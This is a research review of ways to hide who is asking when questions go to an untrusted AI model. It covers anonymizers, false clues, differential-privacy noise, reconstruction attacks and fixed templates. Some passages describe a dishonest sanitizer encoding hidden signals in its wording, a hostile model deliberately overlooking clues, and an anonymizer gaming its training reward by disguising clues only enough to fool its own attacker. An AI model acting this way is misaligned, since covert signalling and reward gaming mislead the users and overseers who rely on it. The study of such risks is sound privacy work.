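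An accuracy of 7.2% is lower than blind guessing would give on a trait like sex, so the rewriting misled the attacker rather than leaving it uncertain. This can backfire if the answerer identifies the method. If a rewriter always makes women sound like men and men sound like women, an answerer that has identified the pattern can recover the true sex by reversing its guess. With four income levels, a rewriter that always picks one of the three wrong levels still reveals about 0.4 bits, because the level it picks can be ruled out. Choosing the target at random from all the values, including the true one, would avoid this, but the rewritten question would then sometimes indicate the true value.

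False clues may also work on only some attackers. When Al Ameen tested a program that planned decoys for the 16 invented people, it halved the number of correct answers from the statistical estimator it was designed to fool but did not have the same effect on a second estimator. In his tests on invented companies, adding neutral true sentences to a document hid nothing, while replacing a revealing statement with a vaguer true one hid the fact from all four language models he tried. Those facts were easy to hide because each appeared in only one place. Still, the result suggests that a sanitizer has to remove the real clue rather than just surround it with others.

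Paudel and colleagues argue that misleading an attacker differs from protecting privacy. If a writer announces a first baby, cutting the words "first baby" widens the likely age range, while adding a remark about college exams makes the attacker confident that the writer is about 21. In their experiments, models told to mislead lowered the attacker's accuracy more than models told to hide, but the attacker stayed more confident in its guesses. A company that acts on those guesses might offer the wrong health services or financial products.

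*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting sensitive details from 384 prompts with replacing them with invented ones, using a second model to score the quality of the answers. When the prompt asked the AI to carry out a specific task, replacing health details lowered the score by 14 points more than deleting them did, because the AI treated the invented condition as real and solved the wrong problem. That 14-point difference was about as large as the largest drop caused by deleting any kind of detail.

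When people wanted sympathy, replacing health details with invented ones worked slightly better than deleting them, by 1.6 points, because the AI still had something to sympathize with. Made-up sums of money also helped a little when the prompt was a problem to solve, because the AI could still show the correct method using the made-up numbers.

For the relative in Hawick, a false town wouldn't harm the medical advice, but a false drug name could be dangerous. False clues are therefore safest on details that don't affect the answer, which are also the easiest for the sanitizer to delete. They are mainly useful against manipulation, because an answerer that thinks it is talking to a carefree student will probably misjudge how to manipulate a worried grandchild.

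### Keeping only what serves the question

Choosing what to delete from a question requires knowing what the asker wants. In *IDT*, Faustini, Tonni and colleagues built a method for texts whose purpose is known in advance. For a product review, for example, one model ranks the words by how much they reveal about the writer's gender, and another ranks them by how much they show whether the writer liked the product. The method changes words that rank high in the first ranking and keeps those that rank high in the second.

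IntentAnony, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a language model to identify the writer's purpose, such as sharing information or expressing a feeling. It then collects the clues to each trait into a chain and decides how much of that trait the purpose requires the text to reveal, on a five-level scale whose strictest level bans revealing it at all. Finally, it rewrites the text, keeping or generalising the clues that serve the purpose and removing the others.

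IntentAnony kept the text much closer to the original than adversarial anonymization did on the same model. Its average utility score, which covers meaning, readability and wording, was 0.92 on both sets of texts, against 0.79 and 0.72 for adversarial anonymization. But some of the clues that a text needs can also help an attacker. Privacy was about equal on one set, where the attacker got 35.3% of traits right, against 36.5% with adversarial anonymization. It was clearly worse on the other, where the attacker got 41.0% right, against 33.4%.

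These texts were Reddit-style posts. Liu and colleagues ran experiments on text closer to questions for an AI, and the value of a detail depended heavily on the request. Removing information about the asker's relationships from a specific task lowered the answer's score by 14.25 points. But people often include details that the AI doesn't need. Removing health information from the same kind of task raised the score by 0.19, and removing financial information from a request for facts raised it by 0.56.

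Liu and colleagues used these findings to train a model that marks each sensitive statement as one to keep, remove or replace, and restores the missing context once the reply arrives. When the model prioritized useful answers, 86.8% of the replies were at least as good as those to the original prompts. When it prioritized privacy, 40.5% of the sensitive statements still got through, partly because it found only 72.7% of them. Sensitive statements can also overlap, so deleting "I'm a student" achieves little if the next sentence mentions studying for exams.

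*Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) takes a more exhaustive approach, searching through possible versions of a prompt for the one that discloses the least while still getting a useful answer. This is a good way to learn how much people could leave out, but an asker couldn't safely do it with an AI they distrust, because every version they tried would reveal something.

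A sanitizer that considers what the user wants to know can remove signal that rewording leaves behind. The tenant with the mouldy bedroom wants to know about a right of access, so the sanitizer could send "In England, must a tenant let in the landlord's damp surveyor before getting an independent survey?" This leaves out the flat roof, the third letter, the shared home and the tenant's certainty about who is to blame. The answerer can't then win the tenant's trust by agreeing about the roof, but it also can't point out that landlords usually have to fix leaking roofs.

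Other questions contain much less that can be removed. Someone who asks how to tell their husband about a secret gambling debt needs advice that accounts for the gambling, the debt, the secrecy and the marriage. A sanitizer has to keep all four details to preserve the question's purpose, and a manipulator could use any of them.

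## Can a weaker trusted sanitizer hide the asker from a stronger model?

A sanitizer has to judge which details in a question could identify the asker, then remove them. A strong model answering the question can probably judge this better than any program people can run at home. There is one argument that this gap doesn't matter and another that it defeats the sanitizer.

### The case for and against

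The argument that a weak sanitizer can be good enough has four steps:

1. The answerer sees only the question that the sanitizer sends.
2. If the sanitizer removes a piece of information and nothing else available to the answerer points to it, no amount of intelligence can bring it back. This follows from the data processing inequality.
3. Removing information takes less skill than drawing conclusions from it. A program can delete "Hawick" without knowing where Hawick is.
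4. A weak sanitizer can therefore remove everything that the question doesn't need.

The argument against it also has four:

1. Some clues mean something only to a model that knows enough. An example comes from Kim, Jeon and Shin (2025), in *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, where a writer remarks that "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here". A well-informed reader can guess that the writer lives in Japan.
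2. A sanitizer that edits a question removes the clues it recognises and keeps everything else.
3. The clues it doesn't recognise therefore reach the answerer.
4. A stronger answerer recognises some of them and can still profile the asker.

The two sides disagree about whether a sanitizer has to recognise a clue to remove it. It doesn't if it drops everything except a few permitted facts. But nearly all the sanitizers researchers have tested keep everything except what looks revealing, so they can only remove the clues they recognise.

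Even then, the sanitizer may need less knowledge than the answerer. It only has to notice that a detail, such as vending machines in walls, is unusual and make it vaguer, even if it doesn't know that the detail suggests Japan. Experiments can show how well this works with a small model.

### Training a small model to anonymize

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o run the adversarial loop on comments by invented people, then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the results. The trained model, SEAL, learned to rewrite a text, guess the writer's traits and judge how much of the meaning remained, so it could run the whole loop without a larger model.

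In August 2026, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh extended this recipe with reinforcement learning. Their method, GRASP, works as follows:

1. They train Llama 3.1 8B on GPT-4o's examples, as in SEAL.
2. They freeze one copy of the model, which serves as both the attacker and the judge of utility.
3. Another copy writes eight versions of each text, and the frozen copy scores them. Privacy makes up 90% of the score and utility 10%. A version gets the lowest possible score if it loses too much utility, or if it is less than half or more than twice as long as the original.
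4. Training makes the writing copy more likely to produce texts like the versions that scored above average.

The privacy score is

0.7 × (1 − g/n) + 0.3 × (1 − c),

where the attacker makes a confident guess about g of the n traits, with an average confidence of c. If it guesses two traits out of eight with an average confidence of 80%, the score is about 0.59.

The finished model rewrites a text in up to five rounds. Between rounds, it tries to extract identifying information from its own draft. A full round takes about 14 seconds on one graphics card, and the text never leaves the machine.

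Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tested it against GLM-5, a far more capable model. The table gives the percentage of traits that GLM-5 inferred correctly and its rating, from 0 to 1, of how much meaning remained. The texts in the hard set reveal traits through context rather than explicit statements. The rows for Qwen3, Gemini and Claude give the results of running the adversarial loop on those models.

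| Anonymizer | Main set: traits inferred | Main set: meaning | Hard set: traits inferred | Hard set: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 1.00 | 78.1 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 | 45.4 | 0.87 | 51.7 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7 | 0.75 | 46.5 | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5 | 0.76 | 45.4 | 0.68 |
| SEAL, most private round | 24.4 | 0.47 | 36.9 | 0.45 |
| GRASP, best-balanced round | 26.0 | 0.61 | 37.9 | 0.48 |
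| GRASP, most private round | 19.5 | 0.42 | 33.2 | 0.36 |

GRASP hid more than the commercial models did, but its most private texts lost more than half their meaning. It turned "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days" into "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live", which nobody could use to give the writer useful advice about money. After five rounds, SEAL had turned the remark about vending machines into "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places".

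Some of GRASP's advantage comes from better sanitizing. After one round on the main set, its texts kept about as much meaning as Claude Haiku's did after five. The published scores imply that GLM-5 inferred about 32% of the traits from GRASP's texts, compared with 36.5% from Claude Haiku's. On the hard set, a combined measure of privacy and utility puts Gemini and Claude slightly ahead of GRASP, because GRASP lost more meaning in achieving its greater privacy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also cheap models from 2025, and their makers had stronger ones.

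GLM-5 may not have been a strong profiler either. Kim and colleagues' attacker, an older OpenAI model, inferred slightly more than GLM-5 from the original texts, scoring 62.5% on the main set and 84.6% on the hard set.

Protection also varied between traits. In GRASP's most private round on the main set, GLM-5's accuracy fell from 47% to 5% for location and from 58% to 8% for occupation, but only from 56% to 54% for income. Some of the correct income guesses were probably luck, since income had only a few possible levels. Still, anyone worried about manipulation would want to hide money troubles more than an occupation.

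### Removing a clue or disguising it

GLM-5 guessed the writer's gender correctly in only 25% of GRASP's most private main-set texts, which is worse than chance. It must have sometimes declined to guess or followed false hints, and false hints may not mislead a better attacker.

GRASP's privacy score is meant to prevent this by penalising every confident guess the frozen attacker makes, right or wrong. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh also trained a version that was penalised only for the attacker's correct guesses. They report that this version learned to keep the revealing clue and reword it just enough to make that weak attacker guess wrong, but GLM-5 could still guess correctly. If so, the sanitizer was hiding people from an attacker like itself but not from a stronger one, as the argument against weak sanitizers predicts.

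The evidence for this account is weaker than it first looks, because the two versions were compared after different numbers of rewriting rounds. On the hard set, GLM-5 inferred 43.0% of traits from the disguising version's texts after two rounds and 37.7% from the normal version's after three. After the same number of rounds, the gap was never more than two percentage points, and in one case the disguising version did slightly better.

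Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*. They built a deliberately bad anonymizer that replaced clues to a patient's sex in medical exam cases with the opposite ones, such as "wife" for "husband". The attacker, GPT-4o-mini, at first gave the patient's true sex an average probability of only 25.2%. When the researchers told it about the swap, the average rose to 76.9% on the same texts.

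The other anonymizers deleted clues or made them more general. The attacker inferred less from the anonymized texts after it was told how these anonymizers worked, as the argument for weak sanitizers would predict for information that is really gone.

*AgentStealth* (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter anonymizer with the kind of reward that Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh warn about, giving it credit for privacy whenever its own attacker guessed wrong. Before training, the model made the attacker's top guess wrong for 56.7% of traits using the ordinary adversarial loop. After training, the figure was 63.7%, close to the 66.4% that the much larger DeepSeek-V3 achieved with the paper's improved version of the loop. Most of the gain came from imitating good examples, and reinforcement learning added only about one percentage point. Some of that protection could still be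 disguise that a stronger attacker might undo.

### Larger anonymizers do better

Larger sanitizers do work better. Staab and colleagues ran the adversarial loop on five Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, and each model combined privacy and utility better than the smaller ones. They point out that the loop's protection is limited by how well its attacker finds the clues. Kim and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained smaller versions of SEAL. Versions with 3 or 4 billion parameters stopped improving after fewer rounds than those with 8 billion. Versions with about 1 billion did worse still, though they beat ordinary redaction and paraphrasing.

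Training a small model only to profile and anonymize people can bring it closer to a large one at this task than their general abilities suggest. After one round on the main set, the evaluator could infer 39.1% of traits from texts edited by SEAL, compared with 43.4% for GPT-4o, which had produced SEAL's training examples. Shao and colleagues' training also raised their small model's accuracy as an attacker on unedited texts from about 50% to 65%, roughly level with DeepSeek-V3.

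The sanitizer needs broad knowledge of the world, since clues about the asker can involve anything from Japanese apartments to halftime shows. It can be weaker than the answerer at mathematics and programming, but world knowledge is harder to fit into a small model. Training on examples from GPT-4o mostly teaches the sanitizer to look for the clues GPT-4o detected, and a newer answerer may detect more.

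### Same text, different attackers

Staab and colleagues had different models try to infer personal traits from the same texts, which GPT-4 had anonymized. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B inferred clearly less than the stronger models did. A small sanitizer that checks its own work could therefore stop too early, when it can no longer guess the asker's traits but a stronger model still can.

The three strongest attackers mostly agreed, which suggests that extra ability may stop helping once most of the clues are gone. However, all three models are now old.

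Duong and colleagues also compared anonymized versions of the same texts under three families of attacker. Changing the family changed the result in 124 of 504 comparisons, usually because a difference became measurable or stopped being measurable. It reversed which version was more private in only five. Testing with a weaker attacker can therefore help in choosing between sanitizers, but it can't show how much a stronger attacker would learn from the sanitized text.

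None of these experiments used the strongest current models. Of the five models that Desai and colleagues compared, Claude Fable 5.2 was the best at naming writers, but nobody in these studies tested it on texts from GRASP, SEAL or AgentStealth. GLM-5 could still infer a third of the traits from GRASP's most private versions of the hard texts. A better profiler might infer more, but nobody has measured how much.

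### Traits that nobody trained it to hide

SEAL, GRASP and AgentStealth learned to hide only the eight traits, such as age and income, used in the original tests of the adversarial loop. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say that hiding other traits, such as health or political views, would require new examples and more training. They also say that nobody has tested how well their model hides traits outside the list. A general instruction-following model is more flexible, because anyone can add a trait such as "loneliness" to its prompt.

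Widening the list of identifying details can help a lot. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026), the sanitizer first makes a list for each text. A model with web search reads the original and looks for anything that might identify the person, such as an unusual project or career path. A second model then rewrites the text several times to find the passages that reveal these details. It masks those passages, writes several replacements for them and chooses the set that reveals the least.

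They tested this on 53 real interviews in which an AI agent had already identified the speaker, or a small group that included the speaker. Three new agents with web search, running on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then tried to identify the speakers from the rewritten interviews. Each agent succeeded in at most 7 of the 53 cases, compared with 10 to 12 after the ordinary adversarial loop, which looked for the usual eight traits, and 26 to 40 after standard redaction.

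This is probably the best evidence that a weaker sanitizer can hide a person's name from stronger models. Some of the tests used Qwen3.5-27B, which can run on a powerful home computer, to rewrite the interviews, and its versions kept about 76% of the information a researcher would want. But 53 interviews is a small sample. The small model also relied on the list from DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which read the unprotected interviews and searched the web for details in them. Someone hiding from strong models might not want any of them to do that.

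### What the answerer already knows

An answerer can use web search to learn things that the sanitizer doesn't know. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) describes attacks that retrieve background documents and have a language model use them to work out what the masked words were. This can work even when the masking itself is perfect, because the attacker finds the same facts outside the masked text.

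*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether models could identify people from 822 synthetic interviews based on public information about real people. Three open models identified between 15% and 28% of the people from memory alone, and more with search. When the right person appeared in an agent's search results, the agent named them more than 88% of the time. The hard part was finding a page about the person, so a single distinctive phrase that works as a search term can reveal who someone is even after careful editing.

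The researchers then masked names, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects the agents had identified. In 85.3% of these interviews, at least one attacker still identified the subject. This measure is stricter than a single attacker's success rate, but it is sensible for people who don't know which model they will face. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy. Several models detected the resulting contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

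These people had public profiles, and most askers are harder to look up. But an answerer can also have private information, such as the asker's earlier questions. If the asker wrote about a hearing aid last month, a sanitized question about "a medical device" may not hide much. A sanitizer could guard against this by keeping a record of everything it has sent. That record still wouldn't include what the answerer has learned from other sources, or show which harmless-looking details would help identify the asker.

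### Can the asker trust the sanitizer?

A larger sanitizer could avoid the weakness of a small one, but strong models mostly run on companies' servers, so the asker would have to send the original question to one company to hide it from another. *Look Twice before You Leap* calls this the privacy paradox. It points out that the company running the anonymizer certainly receives the original text, while an attacker who sees the anonymized version may fail to guess a trait.

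Running the sanitizer on the asker's own machine avoids that exposure but doesn't make the sanitizer trustworthy. The small models described here learned from the output of larger ones (GPT-4o for SEAL and GRASP, DeepSeek-V3 for AgentStealth). If the larger model consistently overlooks some kind of clue, the small one probably will too. A hostile larger model could overlook clues deliberately, and the asker may be hiding from the larger model's maker.

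A dishonest sanitizer could hide signals about the asker in its wording, for example by beginning questions from anxious people with "Could" and those from calm people with "Can". The data processing inequality wouldn't prevent this, because it only stops a sanitizer from revealing more than the original question did. These studies found no such behaviour, but they didn't look for it, and reading the output is unlikely to expose it.

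Duong and colleagues' own anonymizer, SACC, is easier to check than a language model because it uses word lists and a grammar parser. A reviewer can trace every edit to a rule, and the same text always produces the same output. SACC takes about 0.17 seconds per medical case on an ordinary processor, but it is much weaker than a language model. The researchers scored texts from 0, where the text made the attacker no more confident about a trait, to 1, where it made the attacker certain. SACC lowered the average score for medical cases from 0.84 to 0.64. It mostly removes words that state a trait outright, so it would miss the vending machines.

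### Editing a question or composing a new one

All of these sanitizers edit parts of what the asker wrote, which makes clues spread across the whole text hard to remove. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Text Anonymization*, Ebrahimi (2026) added attackers that looked specifically for signs of a writer's traits in their style, to help the anonymizer. This made little difference. Across four designs, the correct answer was still among the attacker's three best guesses for 24% to 27% of traits. Explicit clues decreased, but signs in the style mostly remained. Ebrahimi concludes that these signs were harder to remove by changing individual phrases than to notice. The experiment used only 100 invented profiles and couldn't rule out small differences between the designs.

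A sanitizer could instead compose a new question from a short list of permitted facts. Suppose someone in Tokyo writes a long, tired message about the vending machine built into their apartment wall, which hums all night, and asks whether the landlord has to move it. The process might go like this:

1. A small model reads the message and fills in a list with room for only the problem, the people involved and the request. Here it writes "noisy machine in wall at night", "tenant and landlord" and "have it moved".
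2. The asker checks the list and removes anything that isn't needed.
3. A separate program, which never sees the original message, writes: "A machine in the wall of a rented flat is noisy at night. Can the tenant make the landlord move it?"

The asker's spelling, tone, order of ideas and passing remarks all disappear, whether or not anything recognised them as clues. If F is the list of facts and S is the new question, then

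I(A;S) ≤ I(A;F),

so the new question can't reveal more about the asker than the list does. This holds only if the program that writes the question has no other information about the asker. If the same model reads the message and writes the question, it may carry over the asker's phrasing or assumptions.

Composing also changes the effect of a weak sanitizer's mistakes. If an editor misses a clue, the clue reaches the answerer and the asker may never find out. A composer that misses a fact makes the answer worse, which the asker might notice and then decide whether to add the fact. Composing also protects traits outside the usual eight as much as the others. For example, a mention of loneliness stays out unless it belongs on the list.

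The small model still has to choose what goes on the list. If it writes "vending machine" instead of "machine", the clue to Japan gets through, and the asker may not spot it either. Facts that are common individually can also be rare in combination. The tenant's rights depend on the country, so a useful question has to name Japan or ask about several countries at once. Recognising clues still matters, but only in a few short entries rather than everything the asker wrote. Fixed templates reduce the risk further by limiting what each entry can contain.

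None of the experiments above tested composition against a strong profiler, so its advantage over editing rests mainly on this reasoning. SACC provides some indirect support. It edits every word on its lists unless the parser shows that the word describes somebody who doesn't need protection, or nobody at all. In a set of court judgments, the parser couldn't connect 90% of the edited clues to any particular person. When Duong and colleagues limited SACC to editing clues it could connect to a protected person, the leakage score rose by 0.12 for the court judgments and 0.08 for the medical cases.

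## Adding random noise for a provable limit

Random noise can limit what any model, including future ones, learns from a question. The program that adds the noise doesn't have to recognise clues to who is asking. Experiments can show only how well a sanitizer hides people from the models that researchers tested, and a stronger model may soon come out.

### What the guarantee covers

The idea comes from surveys about embarrassing subjects. Suppose each person uses a random number that nobody else sees to decide how to answer a yes-or-no question, giving their true answer with 73% probability and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then about 2.7 times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no. It is some evidence about the person, but they can plausibly deny that it is their true answer.

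Local differential privacy applies this to any message. "Local" means that the asker's own machine adds the noise before sending anything. A randomised sanitizer M is ε-private if, for every pair of questions x and x′ and every possible output z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z].

No output can be more than e^ε times as likely under one question as under another. The survey method has an ε of 1, so its limit is e, or about 2.7 times.

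Suppose an answerer is comparing two possible askers. By Bayes' rule, it should multiply its earlier odds by the ratio of how likely each person was to produce the message it received. That ratio can't exceed e^ε. Intelligence and background knowledge may help the answerer estimate the odds, but they can't raise the ratio above this limit, because the noise doesn't depend on the answerer's knowledge. The data processing inequality didn't guarantee such a limit for an answerer with other sources of information.

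The table shows the most that an answerer could conclude from one message.

| ε | Largest ratio | Two equally likely askers: certainty about one | 10,000 hospital staff: probability of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% | 99.998% |

An ε of 5 gives almost no protection to someone who is one of two suspects, but it still protects someone who is one of 10,000 hospital staff. The guarantee offers the hospital staff little protection once ε reaches around 9, where e^ε is about 10,000. If the suspects are everyone on Earth, that happens at around 23.

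The same inequality also limits what the answerer learns about the question. At an ε of 1, the message can carry at most 1.4 bits about what the asker wants to know. At an ε of 5, it can carry about 7 bits, enough to pick one question out of roughly 150. A private sanitizer would have to make "Can my nan skip her warfarin?" hard to tell apart from "How long should I boil an egg?", which would make both impossible to answer. Researchers have therefore protected smaller units than a whole question, or accepted a much larger ε.

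### Replacing words with random neighbours

The oldest text mechanisms protect one word at a time. MADLIB, for example, represents each word's meaning as a list of 300 numbers, adds random noise to them, and substitutes whichever word is now closest. It uses a weaker guarantee called metric differential privacy, in which the limit is e^(ε × d), where d is the distance between two words' lists. This means "warfarin" has to be hard to tell from the names of similar drugs, but not from "bicycle".

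*Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models* (Pang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes a short self-introduction sanitized at an ε of 8 per word. "I teach English to pay the bills" became "i teach english it pay in cards". The sanitized text still contained the writer's first name (Tony), the city of Taichung and his origins in Nova Scotia.

Protecting each word doesn't protect the writer, because the privacy losses add up. If each of n words has a privacy budget of ε, the whole text has a budget of nε. In *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025) used Yelp reviews that averaged 209 words, so even an ε of 1 per word came to about 208 per review. The mechanism also replaces words one for one, which reveals the exact length of the original.

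They then tried to identify which of ten people had written each review. On the original texts, a classifier was right 95% of the time. At an ε of 1 per word, MADLIB destroyed nearly all the meaning, leaving a similarity to the original of only 0.17 out of 1. A classifier trained on ordinary reviews then identified only 20% of the authors. But one trained on reviews with the same kind of noise, which an answerer could easily produce, still identified 73.5%.

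Some newer methods add more noise to some parts of a text than to others. *ReCast* (2026) describes one called STAMP, which sets the privacy budget for different parts according to how sensitive they are and how much the task needs them. This should preserve more of the question, but it requires the sanitizer to recognise what is sensitive, which adding noise was meant to avoid.

### Sampling a random paraphrase

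A paraphrase can protect the whole text at once. *Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) introduced DP-Prompt, a paraphrasing method that uses the randomness language models already have. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random, favouring high scores. Raising a setting called the temperature, T, makes the choice more random.

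Suppose the scores always lie between b₁ and b₂. Changing the original question can then change the probability of any one token by a factor of at most e^(2(b₂ − b₁)/T). For a paraphrase of n tokens,

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

If a paraphrase of "Can my nan skip her warfarin?" has ten tokens and the scores span a range of 10, ε is 133 at a temperature of 1.5, which Utpala and colleagues used for their main results. Lowering ε to 5 would require a temperature of 40. The best token would then be only 1.3 times as likely as the worst, so the paraphrase would be ten tokens drawn almost at random from the model's vocabulary.

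In practice, DP-Prompt's protection comes more from paraphrasing than from the theorem. With GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5, the paraphrased film reviews revealed the writer's opinion of the film as reliably as the originals. An attacker trained on ordinary reviews identified the author among ten people with an F1 score of about 0.45, down from 0.99, but one trained on paraphrases still scored about 0.89. With a smaller model, Flan-T5, a weaker attacker also trained on paraphrases fell to 0.11, close to guessing, but only at a temperature that made positive and negative reviews nearly impossible to tell apart.

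Small programming choices can also void the guarantee. Many programs let a model choose only among its 40 highest-scoring tokens. A token might be in the top 40 for one question but not for another, so its appearance in the output can rule out the second question. Li, Zhao and colleagues found a similar flaw in the released code for Preempt, a tool that adds noise to numbers in prompts. The code chooses the range of possible outputs from the true number, so 99 can turn into 2 but 100 can't. A 2 in the prompt therefore rules out 100, whatever ε is set to.

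Even correct guarantees are hard to compare. In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) ran six mechanisms on a customer's comment that ended with a request not to share their name or email address. At a stated ε of 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the comment almost word for word, while ADePT returned a string of unrelated words that included "barcelona" and "flood". The results differed mainly because DP-Prompt's ε applied to each token and ADePT's to the whole sentence. At an ε of 10, none of the six produced a usable version.

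They also measured how often an attacker could tell which of two texts a noisy version came from. For ADePT and one other sentence-level method, the attacker did little better than guessing, even at an ε of 1,000. So a huge ε means only that the theorem no longer rules out a leak, and the asker again has to rely on tests against particular attackers. The attacker here was Qwen3-8B, which is far weaker than the models people want to hide from.

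### Scrambling characters

The newest of these mechanisms, from *Protecting User Prompts via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026), changes individual characters. It keeps each character with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 93) and otherwise replaces it with one of the 93 other printable characters. The AI receives the scrambled text, repairs what it can and then does the task. Common words should be easy to repair from context, while rare strings such as surnames and phone numbers should be lost.

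They tested this on medical records, with GPT-4o mini doing the repairs. "Sensitive" words were names, locations, contact details and record numbers.

| ε per character | Characters unchanged (%) | Other words restored (%) | Sensitive words restored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37 | 4.7 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 61 | 42.9 | 6.0 |
| 5.5 | 72 | 70.0 | 17.9 |
| 6 | 81 | 83.1 | 33.9 |
| 7 | 92 | 92.5 | 74.1 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 91.1 |

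Batan Arachchige and colleagues recommend 5.5 for this model. At that setting, summaries of the scrambled records were about 80% similar to summaries of the originals. The model restored street names less often than cities and states, which come from a short list of familiar names.

The warfarin question has 24 characters, not counting spaces. At an ε of 5.5, about seven of them would change, giving something like this:

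> C4n mT naQ sk]p h&r wa7farPn?

Most people could read that, and so could a language model. The total ε is 24 × 5.5, or 132, almost the same as for the paraphrase. For a total of 5, each character's ε could be only about 0.2, and the sanitizer would then keep 1.3% of the characters, an average of one for every three such questions.

This mechanism can hide an unusual surname, and it probably hides typing errors too, since they are indistinguishable from the noise. But, as with invisible characters, a question that is readable enough to answer still reveals its content to the answerer, including that the asker has a nan on warfarin.

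### How a model can undo the noise

Restoring a scrambled question is also a reconstruction attack. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible attack on word replacement. Suppose the noise turns "warfarin" into "aspirin". For every word that could have been there, the attacker multiplies three probabilities:

1. how often the mechanism turns that word into "aspirin"
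2. how common the word is in ordinary text
3. how well it fits the other noisy words around it

The attacker then picks the word with the highest product. A practical version of this attack improved on the best earlier attack by 46.4% on a standard set of film reviews with ε set to 4.

Language models can do much the same from a few examples. Pang and colleagues showed models pairs of original and noisy texts, then asked them to restore new noisy texts. At an ε of 12 per word, the success rate ranged from 72% for Llama 2 to 94% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers think this worked because the models had seen the original texts in training.

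None of this contradicts the theorem, which limits how much a message can change the answerer's probability estimates, whatever they were beforehand. A model that has memorized a million texts needs 20 bits to pick out the right one, which a total ε of 14 allows. At an ε of 12 per word, two words exceed that total.

Correlation between words also helps the attacker. Batan Arachchige and colleagues borrow an example of ten people in one household who either all have a disease or all don't. If each gives a randomised answer with an ε of 1, any one answer is right 73% of the time, but the majority answer is right about 93% of the time. The words of a question are correlated in a similar way, so the answerer can infer "skip" from "warfarin" and vice versa.

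Reconstruction doesn't always help the attacker. Meisenbacher and colleagues had GPT-4o mini restore the noisy Yelp reviews and then trained a new classifier on the results. At an ε of 1 per word, it identified 25.6% of the authors, compared with 73.5% before restoration. The model had invented fluent text that covered up some of the remaining clues. On work emails at an ε of 10 per word, however, restoration raised the success rate of a classifier trained on ordinary emails from 12% to 23%. A sanitizer could therefore benefit from restoring its own noisy text before sending it. If it sends the noisy version, the answerer can try the attack both with and without restoration.

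Noise strong enough to stop reconstruction usually ruins the text. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) tested adding noise to the internal numbers passed between two computers running a model together. At a noise level of 0.2, the reconstruction attack was still 79% accurate. At 0.5, its accuracy fell to 31%, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 18 to nearly 3,000.

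### Running out of privacy

Budgets add up across questions as well as words. If an answerer can link n questions to one asker, and each has an ε-private disguise with fresh noise, the total can reach nε. Suppose one of the 10,000 hospital staff somehow gets useful answers at an ε of 1 per question. After five questions, the answerer could be up to 1.5% sure that this person was the asker. The limit rises to 69% after ten questions and 99.998% after twenty. Somebody who asked one question a day would have almost no guaranteed protection left in under three weeks.

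These are worst cases, and the actual leak may be smaller. Li, Zhao and colleagues measured it for Preempt, using the same synthetic firms and hidden profit margins as their other tests. At an ε of 2 per number, the attacker got close to the true margin 18.9% of the time after one question and 51.1% after sixteen. Going from one question to sixteen raised the rate by 16.7 percentage points at an ε of 1 and 8.3 points at 0.5. Preempt's flaw with ranges means the nε limit doesn't strictly apply to it, but the researchers found the flaw alone caused almost none of the increase.

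Reusing one disguise protected the firms' margins better than changing it each time, and it helps here too. Companies that collect usage statistics randomise each fact once and keep sending the same noisy version, so the privacy loss stays at ε. But people mostly go back to an AI because something has changed or they have a different question, and each new fact needs its own share of the privacy budget.

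## Fixed question templates and structured forms

With a fixed form, the asker chooses from questions written in advance, so the answerer never sees the asker's own words. This can limit what any answerer learns about who is asking, as random noise does, but it leaves the question readable.

A template is a fixed question whose only variable parts are slots, which take their values from set lists. A pharmacy's advice service might offer this one:

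> What should an adult do who takes [medicine] and [problem]?

The first slot could list ten common medicines, including warfarin and insulin. The second could list five problems: has run out, has missed a dose, has taken a double dose, wants to drink alcohol, or has started an antibiotic. The relative in Hawick would pick "warfarin" and "has run out". The form has no field for the town, the grandmother or the panic, so no sanitizer has to recognise them as clues.

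### Ways to restrict a question

The simplest form is multiple choice, where the asker picks a complete question from a list. A more compact form uses typed slots, each of which accepts one kind of value, such as a medicine or an age band. Multiplying the number of options in each slot gives the number of possible questions. The pharmacy's form allows 10 × 5 = 50. Adding one slot with three age bands and another with three lengths of time until the next prescription would raise this to 450.

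A controlled vocabulary lets people write their own sentences using only approved words. This removes misspellings and rare words but barely limits what people can send. Five words chosen from a list of 500 can form 31 trillion sequences, and even if grammar ruled out most of them, enough would remain to tell people apart.

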